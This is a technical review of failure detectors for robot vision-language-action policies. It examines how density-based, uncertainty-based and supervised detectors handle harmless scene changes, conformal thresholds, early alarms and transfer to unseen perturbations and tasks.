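The scene around a robot can change even when the task stays the same, for example when someone bumps the camera, leaves fruit on the table or switches on a lamp. Each change can raise a density-based detector's score, but an alarm is useful only if the change also makes the policy likely to fail.

Researchers disagree about how reliably an unfamiliar scene predicts failure. Xu and colleagues built FAIL-Detect on the reasoning that errors compound once the view is unfamiliar, so a detector that responds to the first unfamiliar view can warn the operator before anything has visibly gone wrong. Römer and colleagues (2026) write that, for modern generalist policies, a shift in the observations is not by itself a reliable sign of failure. Such policies have learned from many scenes and may work well beside a bowl of fruit they have never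 seen, in which case the alarm would stop a run that was going well.

### False alarms in changed scenes

Römer and colleagues compared two density-based detectors, logpZO and RND, with their own score, VFD, which measures how much two trained copies of a policy disagree about the next movement. They trained logpZO and RND on the same demonstrations as the policy. They set the thresholds using 10 or 20 successful rollouts per task, all in familiar scenes. With these thresholds, a detector should stop roughly 10% to 20% of successful rollouts in familiar scenes. The table gives the true negative rates.

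| Test | logpZO | RND | VFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, no change to the scene | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| LIBERO-Plus, perturbed scenes | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Physical robot, new objects in the background | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

The paper cites the averages as evidence that VFD copes better with benign shift. But the averages include Push-T, where nothing in the scene changed, so they understate how often logpZO and RND flag successful runs when the scene does change. In the two tests where it did, logpZO raised no alarm in 43% of successful runs and RND in about 38%, compared with about 77% for VFD.

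LIBERO-Plus changes one thing at a time, which makes it possible to examine the effect of each change separately. The policy, SmolVLA, succeeded in 79% of attempts at the unperturbed tasks. The next table gives its success rate under each perturbation, followed by each detector's true positive and true negative rates.

| Perturbation | Policy succeeds | logpZO | RND | VFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 34% | 0.99, 0.32 | 1.00, 0.22 | 0.90, 0.54 |
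| Sensor noise | 37% | 1.00, 0.31 | 1.00, 0.33 | 0.94, 0.66 |
| Robot's starting pose | 39% | 0.99, 0.49 | 0.99, 0.46 | 0.91, 0.65 |
| Background | 55% | 0.99, 0.33 | 1.00, 0.33 | 0.94, 0.60 |
| Lighting | 60% | 1.00, 0.27 | 1.00, 0.29 | 0.94, 0.66 |
| Object layout | 64% | 0.98, 0.50 | 0.98, 0.43 | 0.86, 0.77 |

When the camera was moved, logpZO caught 99% of failures but cleared only 32% of successes. Out of 50 runs that would have succeeded, logpZO would stop 34 and RND would stop 39. Watching the policy's actions, as VFD does, reduces these false alarms to 23 but doesn't eliminate them.

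The false alarm rate also doesn't reflect how much a change hurts the policy. New lighting and new object layouts hurt it about equally, but logpZO stopped 73% of successful runs under new lighting and 50% under a new layout. The detector seems to respond to how much the image changes, and new lighting changes nearly every pixel.

The table shows what share of alarms would be correct at the rates above, alongside the share for a detector that always fires.

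| Perturbation | Always fires | logpZO | VFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 66% | 74% | 79% |
| Lighting | 40% | 48% | 65% |

For either perturbation, an operator learns only slightly more from a logpZO alarm than that the scene has changed. Alarms would be even less informative with a more capable policy. In another LIBERO-Plus test, described below, the VLA π0.5 succeeded in 96% of attempts under lighting changes. If logpZO had the same error rates with π0.5, 100 rollouts would produce about 74 alarms, of which 4 would be correct.

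The Push-T results also suggest that the density-based detectors were mainly detecting the changed scene rather than the failures themselves. The policy failed in 80% of Push-T rollouts without any perturbation, but RND caught only 15% of those failures, and logpZO caught about 19%, judging by its reported balanced accuracy. In changed scenes, the detectors caught almost every failure. Push-T is a different task with a different policy, so the comparison is not exact.

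### What an early alarm is worth

The density-based detectors raised alarms much earlier than the others. On LIBERO-Plus, the average alarm on a failed rollout came at 13% of the longest rollout's length for logpZO and 11% for RND, compared with 32% for VFD, 35% for STAC and 44% for ACE. If the longest rollout lasts 500 steps, logpZO raises its alarm around step 65 on average and VFD around step 160.

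Some of this speed comes from raising alarms on almost every rollout. Römer and colleagues therefore rank detection times only among methods that catch at least 40% of failures and raise no alarm on at least 40% of successes. They also report a version of balanced accuracy in which a detected failure counts for less the later the alarm comes. A detector that raises an alarm at the first step of every rollout gets 0.5 on this measure. Once early warning counted, the density-based detectors came out ahead on the physical robot, with 0.64 for logpZO and 0.61 for RND against 0.58 for VFD. On LIBERO-Plus, VFD was slightly ahead, with 0.65 against 0.62 for each of the other two.

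Whether the speed is worth the false alarms depends on how bad each error is. The physical test had 67 failures and 85 successes. At the reported rates, logpZO would catch about 60 of the failures and stop 43 of the successes, while VFD would catch about 40 and stop 11. logpZO would therefore catch 20 more failures but interrupt 32 more successful runs. It is the better choice if a missed failure is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a needless stop, as it would be when the robot is carrying a pan of hot oil. VFD is probably better for a robot stacking plastic bowls, with a person walking over after every alarm.

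### Why the guarantee lapses

Xu and colleagues describe the conformal guarantee on false alarms as distribution-free, meaning that it holds for scores with a distribution of any shape. The guarantee still requires that distribution to stay the same between calibration and use.

The guarantee limits how often a new successful run ranks above the calibration runs, but only if the new run resembles them. After someone moves the camera, the scores of all new runs may rise, even successful ones. Successful runs then tend to rank above the calibration runs, and the guarantee no longer applies.

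A modest rise in scores is enough to cause more false alarms. Suppose the peak scores of successful rollouts follow a normal distribution and the threshold allows 10% false alarms in familiar scenes. The table shows the false-alarm rate if a new scene adds the same amount to every peak.

| Rise, in standard deviations | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 22% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 1.6 | 62% |
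| 2 | 76% |
| 3 | 96% |

On LIBERO-Plus, logpZO stopped 63% of successful rollouts on average, which in this simple model corresponds to a rise of about 1.6 standard deviations. Collecting more calibration rollouts in the old scene would only give a more precise estimate of the old threshold.

Something weaker than the original guarantee does survive. Let $P$ be the distribution of scores in familiar successes and $Q$ the distribution in successes after the change. Then

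$$\text{false-alarm rate under } Q \;\le\; \alpha + d_{\text{TV}}(P, Q),$$

where $d_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a distance of 0.5, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 60%. An engineer usually can't compute the distance in advance either, because that would require successful rollouts from the new scene.

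Xu and colleagues write that when a score leaves the band, one can confidently reject that the input is in-distribution. That conclusion is correct after a camera has moved, because the input no longer resembles the calibration runs. But it is a mistake to infer that the run will therefore fail, since the guarantee doesn't cover that inference.

### When nearly every success looks like a failure

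Xu and colleagues saw the effect on physical robots. In one test, they crumpled the red towel that the robot had to fold and placed a blue spatula beside it. The robot still folded the towel in 29 of 50 attempts. In another test, they gave the robot a green towel to wipe up a spill, although its demonstrations contained only white and grey ones. One policy succeeded in 26 of 50 attempts and another in 38.

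When the researchers calibrated the bands only on successes from the familiar setting, most detectors did worse in these altered scenes, and some had a true negative rate close to zero. The same approach had worked well in simulation, even after the camera moved. The researchers found that their physical policies were more sensitive to the changes than the simulated ones.

They argue that many of the successful runs that triggered false alarms were poor ones. The robot often moved slowly or jerkily, and they suggest that such runs should perhaps count as failures. A slow run can indeed cross a time-varying threshold for good reason. Suppose the robot normally makes its second fold between steps 200 and 250, so the band is wide there and narrow afterwards. If the robot makes the same fold at step 300, it gets the same score, but the band is now narrower, so the score can fall outside it.

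The reply has limits. Some scores, including logpZO, depend only on the observation, and a green towel can change the observation before the arm moves. An alarm at that point can't be a response to jerky movement. It would also be unfair to count a run as a success when judging the policy and as a failure when judging the detector. A better test would be to have people rate the quality of each run without knowing which ones triggered an alarm.

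The researchers address this by calibrating a separate band for each setting. For the crumpled towel, they used 17 successful rollouts from the altered scene, 4 to set the band's mean and 13 to set its width. Collecting 17 successes takes about 29 attempts at a success rate of 58%, and 13 rollouts are too few for the intended false-alarm rate of 5%. Recalibration is reasonable for a lasting change, such as a new batch of towels, but it doesn't help with a temporary one, such as a spatula left on the table for ten minutes.

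### Evidence that unfamiliar images predict failure

*DistAL* (O'Mahoney and Havoutis, 2026) provides the best recent support for the opposing view. The paper looks for a measure of how well a robot is doing at each moment. It tests π0.5 on LIBERO, LIBERO-Plus and two physical two-arm tasks, pulling the lid off a pen and unplugging an ethernet cable, and compares five scores as predictors of failure.

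Their preferred score was the average distance from the current image to its 10 nearest training images, measured on features from the policy's vision encoder. Two others applied the Mahalanobis distance and a VAE to the same features. A fourth used nearest-neighbour distance on features from the output of the policy's language model, and the last measured the spread of 16 sampled action chunks. The table gives AUROC for whole rollouts, computed from each rollout's mean score.

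| Score | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | Pen lid | Ethernet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, vision features | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| VAE, vision features | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Mahalanobis, vision features | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Spread of sampled actions | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Nearest neighbour, language-model output | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.57 |

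Nearest-neighbour distance did better than Mahalanobis distance in all four settings, and much better than the action-based score on LIBERO-Plus. Distance from the training images is clearly informative about failure. The same score was weaker for individual steps, with an AUROC of 0.76 on LIBERO-Plus and a mean of 0.67, partly because an early frame from a rollout that later fails often looks like a frame from a successful one.

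These results are compatible with the false alarms that Römer and colleagues found, because AUROC doesn't measure how many successes an old threshold would stop. It also pools easy and hard scenes. Before any further training, π0.5 succeeded in 41.5% of attempts with a moved camera and in 96.0% under new lighting. If a test contained equal numbers of both, a score based only on whether the camera had moved would have an AUROC of about 0.82, nearly as high as the 0.84 in the table. An alarm using that score would stop every attempt with a moved camera, including those that would have succeeded.

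The LIBERO-Plus figure is therefore good evidence that unfamiliar scenes are riskier, but much weaker evidence that the distance predicts which rollouts in an unfamiliar scene will fail. Rollout length may also raise the score. Distances tended to grow during an episode, and failed rollouts were longer, so their averages include more of the late, distant frames.

The choice of features could explain some of the disagreement between the two papers. Römer and colleagues gave their density-based detectors internal values from a middle layer of SmolVLA's language model. O'Mahoney and Havoutis found that features from the output of π0.5's language model were far less useful than those from the vision encoder. On ordinary LIBERO, detection with the language-model features ranked most failures below successes. The layers and policies differ, but logpZO and RND might have done better with plain visual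 features.

### Familiarity as a training signal

O'Mahoney and Havoutis then used the distance to improve the policy. They gave each step of a recorded rollout a higher reward the closer its image was to the training data, and added a large penalty at the end of a failed rollout. They also trained a second network to predict the total reward still to come. They labelled as "good" the actions that turned out best relative to this prediction, trained the policy with those labels, and instructed it at runtime to produce good actions. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with a reward that depended only on the outcome and the number of steps.

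The table gives the policy's success rate under each LIBERO-Plus perturbation, so it tests whether the distance is useful for guiding training, not whether it can detect failures at runtime.

| Perturbation | Before training | Outcome reward | Distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 41.5% | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Sensor noise | 59.8% | 76.1% | 73.9% |
| Robot's starting pose | 65.3% | 67.3% | 67.3% |
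| Wording of the instruction | 76.6% | 65.2% | 65.6% |
| Object layout | 77.8% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Background texture | 89.3% | 92.3% | 100.0% |
| Lighting | 96.0% | 95.6% | 93.3% |

The distance reward did better than the outcome reward when the camera position or background texture changed, and slightly worse when the lighting or sensor noise changed. O'Mahoney and Havoutis note that the two slightly worse results are within the variation between training runs. They add that these results could also fit a reward that penalizes harmless visual changes, which is the training counterpart of a false alarm. Both rewards made the policy worse when the layout or the instruction changed. The researchers suspect that these scenes still look familiar even though the correct behaviour is different, so the early images don't separate success from failure.

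The physical tasks suggest a similar limit. The distance had an AUROC of 0.94 on the cable task, where an ethernet cable that is still plugged in is easy to see. When a pen lid slips out of a correct grasp, the images hardly change, and the AUROC for individual steps was 0.56, close to chance. The distance reward also helped training more on the cable task, where the success rate rose from 46% to 72% with the outcome reward and to a reported 87% with the distance reward. On the pen task, it rose from 42% to 48% with the outcome reward and 52% with the distance reward, which the researchers treat as a tie.

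O'Mahoney and Havoutis also describe two cases in which familiarity does not predict success. A robot that stays near its starting position never finishes the task, although it sees only familiar images, and one that recovers from a mistake in a new way may leave the familiar region and still succeed.

### Measuring only the changes that matter

If a green towel and a slipping cup both raise the score, the detector needs another way to distinguish the harmless change from the failure. FIPER raises an alarm only when the observation is unfamiliar and the actions are uncertain. Other methods try to identify which part of the scene matters, use a second model to check each alarm, or monitor results instead of appearance.

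Before deployment, *RAFAIL* chooses what to measure. A vision-language model lists the objects that matter for the task, using frames from successful demonstrations. The program monitors the relationship between every pair of listed objects, so four objects give six relationships. It finds the objects in the images, tracks them and represents each pair by its three-dimensional points. A blue spatula that isn't on the list therefore doesn't directly affect the scores.

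To learn when each pair matters, the vision-language model compares two short clips and judges in which one a given relationship matters more. A smaller network then learns to give each relationship an importance between 0 and 1. If $r^{(0)}$ and $r^{(1)}$ are its outputs for the two clips, and $y$ is 1 when the second clip should rank higher and −1 when the first should, training minimizes

$$\log\!\Big(1 + e^{-y\,(r^{(1)} - r^{(0)})/\tau}\Big).$$

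The loss is small when the two outputs are in the right order and grows when they are reversed. The constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss changes. These comparisons are easier to obtain than absolute numbers, since a model can rank the grip on the cup as more important now than before without having to score its importance as 0.7 or 0.8.

At runtime, a separate density-based detector monitors each relationship, taking into account how far the task has advanced. It can raise an alarm only when a relationship that is important at that moment is in an unusual state. On three physical tasks, *RAFAIL* had a balanced accuracy of 73.4%, compared with 65.2% for the best competing method based on unfamiliarity or uncertainty. It doesn't need access to the policy's embeddings, but the policy must learn to output importance and progress along with its actions. The list of objects is also a weakness,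 because if the arm knocks over a glass that the vision-language model left out, the monitored relationships may not change.

*FIDeL* (2026) uses a vision-language model to filter out harmless deviations after the density-based detector raises an alarm. *RAFAIL* describes how this type of filter works. When the detector's score exceeds its conformal threshold, the program marks the unusual region on the camera image with a heatmap. A general vision-language model then uses the marked image to classify the deviation as harmless or a failure. Running the model only after an alarm takes less computation than running it constantly.

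A filter can only cancel alarms, so it can't catch a failure that the first detector missed. With a moved camera, logpZO missed only 1% of failures, so this limitation matters little there. Suppose a filter cancels 80% of the false alarms and wrongly cancels 20% of the correct ones. The true negative rate would rise from 0.32 to 0.86, the true positive rate would fall from 0.99 to 0.79, and balanced accuracy would rise from about 0.65 to 0.83. The actual gain would probably be smaller. Because the camera stays in its new position, the score may remain above the threshold and trigger the filter at every step, and failing to cancel a single false alarm would stop a healthy run. Vision-language models also have trouble with failures that depend on contact, and a heatmap doesn't supply the missing detail.

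In *Task-Driven Out-of-Distribution Detection with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and Majumdar (2021) judge a new setting by how well the robot performs in it rather than by how it looks. They train a policy together with a bound on how poorly it should perform on average, such as a maximum failure rate, in environments like those used for training. The robot then tries the task several times in the new setting, and they use a statistical test to check whether it does worse than the bound allows. If it does, they conclude that the setting has changed in a way that harms performance.

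Suppose the upper bound on the policy's failure rate is 10%, and the robot fails in four of its first five attempts in a new kitchen. If the bound still held there, the chance of at least four failures would be less than 1 in 2,000, so the detector raises an alarm. If the kitchen has green walls but the robot succeeds in all five attempts, the detector raises no alarm, however strange the images look. Because the detector doesn't measure novelty, benign shift doesn't push the false alarm rate above what the test permits.

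The researchers tested the method on a robot arm that grasped objects with unfamiliar shapes or positions, and on a drone that avoided obstacles in wind. The method detected harmful changes within a handful of trials. But it evaluates a setting rather than a single rollout, and the robot has already failed several times by the time there is enough evidence. An operator could use it to check whether a rearranged workspace is safe for the rest of the day, but would still need another detector to catch a failure in progress, such as a nut slipping.

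## Do supervised detectors work on perturbations they were not trained on?

A classifier trained on labelled outcomes can learn to ignore a harmless change such as a green towel, but its training data cannot include every change the robot will meet. Bhardwaj and colleagues write that supervised detectors need labels and "transfer poorly across perturbations". If they are right, a detector trained on blurred images may work poorly after someone bumps the camera.

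As with new tasks, the detector may rank rollouts poorly, or it may rank them well but need a different threshold. An engineer can reset the threshold using some successful rollouts from the new scene, but fixing a poor ranking usually requires new training data, including failures.

### Learning the blur instead of the failure

*Shortcut learning* occurs when a classifier relies on a feature that correlates with the label in its training data but not reliably elsewhere. Suppose an engineer produces most of her failed rollouts by blurring the camera images. She collects 800 rollouts, half of them blurred. The gripper closes on nothing in 80% of the failures and in the 10% of successes where the robot misses once and tries again.

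| Image | Gripper | Successes | Failures | Share that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | Never closes on nothing | 324 | 8 | 2% |
| Sharp | Closes on nothing | 36 | 32 | 47% |
| Blurred | Never closes on nothing | 72 | 64 | 47% |
| Blurred | Closes on nothing | 8 | 256 | 97% |

A classifier that learns these shares and has an alarm threshold of 50% raises an alarm only when the image is blurred and the gripper has closed on nothing. On rollouts like those in the table, it detects 71% of failures and raises false alarms on 2% of successes.

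Now suppose someone moves the camera. The images are sharp, half the rollouts fail, and the gripper closes on nothing as often as before. The highest possible score is 47%, which is below the detector's threshold, so it never raises an alarm and its balanced accuracy is 0.5. Its AUROC is still 0.85 because an empty gripper still raises the score. With a threshold of 30%, it would catch 80% of failures and wrongly flag 10% of successes.

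In the training data, blur alone gives a balanced accuracy of 0.85, the same as the gripper alone, so nothing in the data favours the gripper. A classifier that learned only the blur would give every rollout the same low score after the camera moves. Its AUROC would be 0.5, and no threshold would separate failures from successes.

The engineer could prevent this by collecting more successful runs with blurred images and more failed runs with sharp ones. If half the blurred runs and half the sharp runs fail, blur no longer predicts the outcome.

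### Holding out a corruption

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their claim on the VLABench rollouts they used for their progress probe. They trained SAFE's two classifiers on normal rollouts and rollouts with two of the four image corruptions, then tested them on the other two corruptions. They trained the probe on normal rollouts only. The table gives AUROC for whole rollouts.

| Corruption | SAFE MLP, trained → held out | SAFE LSTM, trained → held out | Progress probe |
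|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.847 → 0.879 | 0.800 → 0.867 | 0.963 |
| Shifted colours | 0.885 → 0.854 | 0.874 → 0.795 | 0.950 |
| Blur | 0.883 → 0.908 | 0.848 → 0.882 | 0.977 |
| Black squares | 0.823 → 0.934 | 0.819 → 0.883 | 0.948 |
| All four | 0.859 → 0.894 | 0.835 → 0.857 | 0.960 |

The classifiers did worse than the progress probe on this test, but they did no worse on held-out corruptions than on familiar ones. The same is true of single predictions, where the MLP's AUROC was 0.839 on trained corruptions and 0.844 on held-out ones, against 0.871 for the probe. These results don't support the claim that the classifiers transfer poorly, and the paper's own appendix describes the MLP as transferring cleanly.

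Shifted colours are the exception. When the researchers held them out of training, the LSTM's AUROC for single predictions fell from 0.742 to 0.519, close to chance, and the MLP's fell from 0.861 to 0.811. Noise, blur and black squares all hide detail, whereas a colour shift leaves shapes visible. A classifier trained on two of those three detail-hiding perturbations may therefore have learned to recognize missing detail.

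The results are also uncertain. The main text describes three splits, but the appendix implies that the researchers used all six possible pairs of corruptions. For whole rollouts, the MLP's result on held-out corruptions had a standard deviation of 0.063, larger than its apparent gain of 0.035. The LSTM's standard deviation reached 0.148 on black squares.

The corruptions are also a limited test. They change only the image, and the three black squares cover at most 12% of it. None of them moves the camera or an object, or changes the robot's starting pose. The training labels appear to mark corrupted input rather than failure, so detecting a new corruption doesn't show that a classifier can recognize a new failure.

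*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* provides a more direct test because its labels mark the steps shortly before a failure. The researchers ran OpenVLA on five LIBERO-10 tasks, with 100 rollouts under each condition. The policy succeeded in 57 rollouts with clean images and in 17 when a black rectangle covered part of the view. They trained two monitors on the occluded rollouts, then applied them without retraining to rollouts in which the image jittered from side to side.

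One monitor averages the embeddings of failed rollouts and those of successful ones separately, then scores each new step by its position along the line between the two averages. The other is a logistic probe, a weighted sum of the embedding's values with weights trained on the step labels. The table gives AUROC for separating the steps just before a failure from earlier steps in the same failed rollouts.

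| Monitor | Occlusion (trained) | Camera jitter (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.654 | 0.635 |
| Logistic probe | 0.972 | 0.689 |

Here the ranking itself transfers poorly. The logistic probe loses nearly all of its lead over the simpler monitor, and when the researchers added successful rollouts to the test, the simpler monitor was slightly better (0.731 against 0.725). Most of what the probe learned beyond the difference of averages seems to be specific to the occluded rollouts.

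The drop from 0.972 to 0.689 probably overstates the effect of the new perturbation. The training and test runs were separate but shared the same tasks, starting scenes and random seed. An occluded test rollout could therefore be nearly a copy of a training rollout, while a jittered one would soon diverge.

The black rectangle can't explain the high score on occluded rollouts, since it was present both just before the failure and long before it. The probe may instead have learned to recognize late steps, because steps just before a failure tend to come late in a rollout. The paper acknowledges that the transfer to jitter could come from a feature related to task progress or general image quality.

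The researchers also tried a colour shift, but the policy did not fail in any of 100 attempts, so they could not compute an AUROC. This is strange, because the same policy failed in 43 of 100 attempts with clean images.

The researchers set the threshold at the 95th percentile of step scores from clean rollouts, and the logistic probe then raised 3.32 warnings per rollout even without a perturbation. Some of these may have been correct, because clean rollouts can fail too. But the reported figures imply about 380 steps per rollout, so an average of about 19 steps (5%) in each clean rollout would score above the threshold. A threshold based on each rollout's highest score, as in conformal prediction, would have limited false alarms per rollout instead of per step.

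### Training on more kinds of change

A detector may learn the wrong cue, so an engineer can train it on a wider range of changes. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) did this in *SAFECAST* with *contrast sets*, collections of rollouts that repeat a familiar task with a controlled change. In simulation, they added distracting objects or reworded the instruction. On a Franka arm, they also changed the background, introduced new objects and combined visual changes with new wording. They reran the policy after each change, so every rollout had its own actions and outcome.

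They compared four versions of SAFE's MLP detector. One used only ordinary rollouts, and the others added contrast sets to the training data, to the data for the conformal band, or to both. The physical tests included new objects and tasks, clutter, different lighting and altered starting poses. The table gives F1 averaged over nine permitted false-alarm rates from 10% to 90%. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught.

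| Policy and test | Always fires | SAFE | Added to training | Added to calibration | Added to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.527 | 0.713 | 0.752 | 0.737 | 0.753 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.831 | 0.859 | 0.869 | 0.863 | 0.873 |
| π0, physical robot | 0.732 | 0.409 | 0.584 | 0.448 | 0.541 |
| π0-FAST, physical robot | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.811 | 0.753 | 0.805 |

New training data and new calibration data both help, which suggests that the original detector had a poor classifier and a poor threshold. The training data help more in every row, so recalibration alone would leave much of the problem unsolved. The paper suggests that calibration was the larger obstacle for π0-FAST, but the detector's F1 on that policy rose by 0.063 with new training data and by 0.006 with new calibration data. Part of the gain from training may come from having more rollouts, because none of the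 four versions adds the same number of ordinary rollouts instead.

For π0 on the physical robot, a detector that always fires has a higher F1 than all four versions, so the improvement from 0.409 to 0.584 is no evidence of a good detector. The higher F1 doesn't make constant alarms useful, because F1 doesn't count the successful rollouts that a detector correctly leaves alone.

Rajaprakash and colleagues also report a ROC-AUC, which they compute as the area under a curve drawn through the true and false positive rates at the nine thresholds. This differs from the usual AUROC. A detector that always fires gets 0, and values below 0.5 need not be worse than chance. The result also depends on the calibration data. For π0 in simulation, it rose from 0.327 to 0.438 when the researchers changed only those data, although an AUROC computed from the scores alone would have stayed the same.

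Training on both visual and language changes seems to help more than training on either type alone. With OpenVLA in simulation, the best F1 at any threshold was 0.922 with visual contrast sets and 0.959 with visual and language sets together. According to the paper, performance may still fall when the robot meets a change outside the contrast sets. The main results don't separate changes the contrast sets covered from those they didn't, so they are better evidence about broad training than about unseen perturbations.

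Another approach is to identify the kind of perturbation and take it into account, as the two-stage detector in *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) does. Zhu, Liu and Liu ran OpenVLA on ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks under the seven kinds of perturbation in LIBERO-Plus, and 649 of the 1,400 perturbed rollouts failed.

1. Before the robot moves, one classifier decides from the image and instruction whether the input is perturbed, and a second picks one of the seven kinds.
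2. If the input counts as perturbed, a logistic model estimates the risk of failure from the predicted kind, 14 measures of the robot's actions so far and an average of the policy's recent embeddings.

The second classifier identified the kind of perturbation correctly for 91% of the perturbed inputs. Knowing the kind helps predict failure because the policy failed in 77.5% of rollouts with a moved camera but only 27.5% with a new object layout. The table shows how well failure could be predicted from different inputs 60 actions into a rollout, on tasks held out from training. No rollout had ended by then, so differences in rollout length could not help the predictions.

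| Inputs to the risk model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Predicted kind of perturbation | 0.674 |
| Actions | 0.776 |
| Actions and predicted kind | 0.791 |
| Actions, predicted kind and embeddings | 0.850 |

The first row shows how well a detector performs using only the shortcut. In this model, the kind adds little once the actions are known, and the embeddings add more. The full version also outperformed SAFE's MLP (0.806) and LSTM (0.741), which the researchers retrained on the same rollouts.

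These results show that the ranking works on new tasks, but all seven kinds of perturbation were in the training data. The classifier would have to assign a new kind, such as steam on the lens, to one of those seven categories. If it chose camera change, the risk model would add the amount it had learned for camera changes to the score of every such rollout. This would not change the order of those rollouts, but it could push successful ones over the threshold, as in the repairable case with the blurred images.

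VLA-Scope's alarms were unreliable over time, even on the kinds of perturbation it was trained on. At step 60, its risk score was above 0.5 for 71% of eventual failures and 12.5% of eventual successes. But the score fluctuates, and a robot that stops at the first alarm would also stop if the score had passed 0.5 earlier. When any score above 0.5 up to step 60 counts as an alarm, the detector flagged 84% of failures and 51% of successes, and balanced accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.66.

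The first stage can also cause the detector to miss failures. It classified 216 of the perturbed inputs as normal, so the second stage would never have scored them, and 45 of those rollouts failed. The second stage would usually not score failures that begin in an ordinary scene either.

### Error limits on new tasks

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* tested VLA-TuG, the detector that learns from the steps before a failure, on new tasks instead of new perturbations. This is a larger shift, and the test provides evidence about thresholds under it. In LIBERO-X, a simulated benchmark, the researchers held out individual tasks, new combinations of familiar elements, or whole skills such as stacking.

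The early-detection score in the table is the percentage of failures caught by the time they begin, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms would score about 20 at most.

| Held out | VLA-TuG, seen → unseen | SAFE LSTM, seen → unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Individual tasks | 67.9 → 40.2 | 64.6 → 40.4 |
| New combinations | 67.0 → 47.0 | 64.7 → 41.2 |
| Whole skills | 67.8 → 39.0 | 62.5 → 30.1 |
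| One task on a physical robot | 47.6 → 25.8 | 44.5 → 25.1 |

The ranking of rollouts is clearly worse on new tasks. VLA-TuG has its largest advantage when a whole skill is new, and on the physical robot both detectors perform close to chance.

VLA-TuG's threshold transfers better than those of the baselines, but the false-alarm results overstate the difference. The false-alarm limit held in up to 86% of certified runs, compared with at most 21% for the baselines. Certified runs exclude those where VLA-TuG's calibration gives no threshold because the data can't support both error limits, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the limits. The 86% is consistent with six successes in seven certified runs, and the 21% with three in fourteen. If runs without a threshold counted as failures, the best result would be six in fourteen, or 43%.

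A refusal is still useful, because it warns the engineer before deployment that the detector isn't good enough for the chosen limits. The two limits together also give a lower bound on how often an alarm is correct. If a share $\pi$ of rollouts fail, the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$ and the detector catches at least a share $\beta$ of failures, then

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) \ge \frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta + (1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

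With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.6$, at least 56% of alarms are correct when 30% of rollouts fail, but the bound drops to 6% when 2% fail. A perturbation that makes the policy fail more often would raise the bound if both limits still held, but they are not guaranteed to hold on unseen tasks.

### How many failures a detector needs

Supervised detectors need labels, as Bhardwaj and colleagues say, but the number of failures in these studies varies widely. The table gives the number of rollouts used for training, including contrast sets in the SAFECAST rows.

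| Detector and policy | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| SAFECAST, π0 in simulation | 508 | 31 |
| SAFECAST, OpenVLA in simulation | 513 | 193 |
| SAFECAST, π0 on a physical robot | 23 | 53 |
| SAFECAST, π0-FAST on a physical robot | 38 | 40 |
| VLA-Scope, OpenVLA in simulation (all ten tasks) | 751 | 649 |

Contrast sets also make failures easier to collect. For OpenVLA, 44% of the contrast-set rollouts failed, compared with 18% of the ordinary training rollouts. Because of this difference, the detector can lower its training error by recognizing the changes rather than the failures themselves. The 144 contrast-set rollouts that succeeded are therefore as important as the 112 that failed.

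Ahmed and colleagues split a policy's embeddings into many features, most of which are zero at any given step, and named those that reliably coincided with events such as a grasp. A linear classifier then turned the named features into a failure score. In one physical task, a robot put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot. The researchers had only 11 failures for this task, and they tested each attempt with a detector trained on all the others.

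The main version had an AUROC of 0.70 on the stove task and 0.60 on a cup-stacking task, and both confidence intervals included chance (0.5). A variant that the researchers had fixed in advance reached an AUROC of 0.84 on the stove task, catching 8 of the 11 failures with one false alarm. On the cup task, the best variant caught every failure with the second cup but none with the first, because the first-cup failures ended before the robot reached any state the detector had learned to recognize.

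The researchers attribute the problem to the length of the robot recordings. An operator stopped the robot about two seconds after things went wrong, which protected the equipment but left the detector little to learn from. Only 9% to 14% of the frames in a failed attempt showed the failure, compared with 64% to 66% in simulation. The small number of attempts may matter less, because the detector's median AUROC was still between 0.86 and 1.00 when the researchers cut their simulated OpenVLA data to the same number of attempts.

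Labelling a recorded failure can be cheap. For VLA-TuG, Gemini 3.5 Flash marked when and how each failed rollout went wrong for about one cent per failure, and all annotations for 3,180 rollouts cost less than $50. Deciding whether a rollout failed is a separate task, which vision-language models often got wrong on FailBench. On a physical robot, running the attempts and resetting the scene cost more than labelling.

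### Simulated failures and ageing labels

Training in simulation avoids most of those difficulties. Rajaprakash and colleagues trained a detector entirely on simulated LIBERO-Spatial rollouts and calibrated its conformal band on contrast-set rollouts from the physical robot. They report that this detector outperformed one trained and calibrated only on the smaller set of physical rollouts.

The two detectors differed in the amount of training data as well as its source, so the result suggests that many simulated rollouts can be more useful than a few dozen physical ones, not that a single simulated failure is as useful as a physical one. The method also still needs successful physical rollouts to set the threshold. The detector may also learn the wrong timing from simulated failures, because a simulator can let a stuck arm push against a drawer until time runs out, while an operator wants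 the alarm within a second or two.

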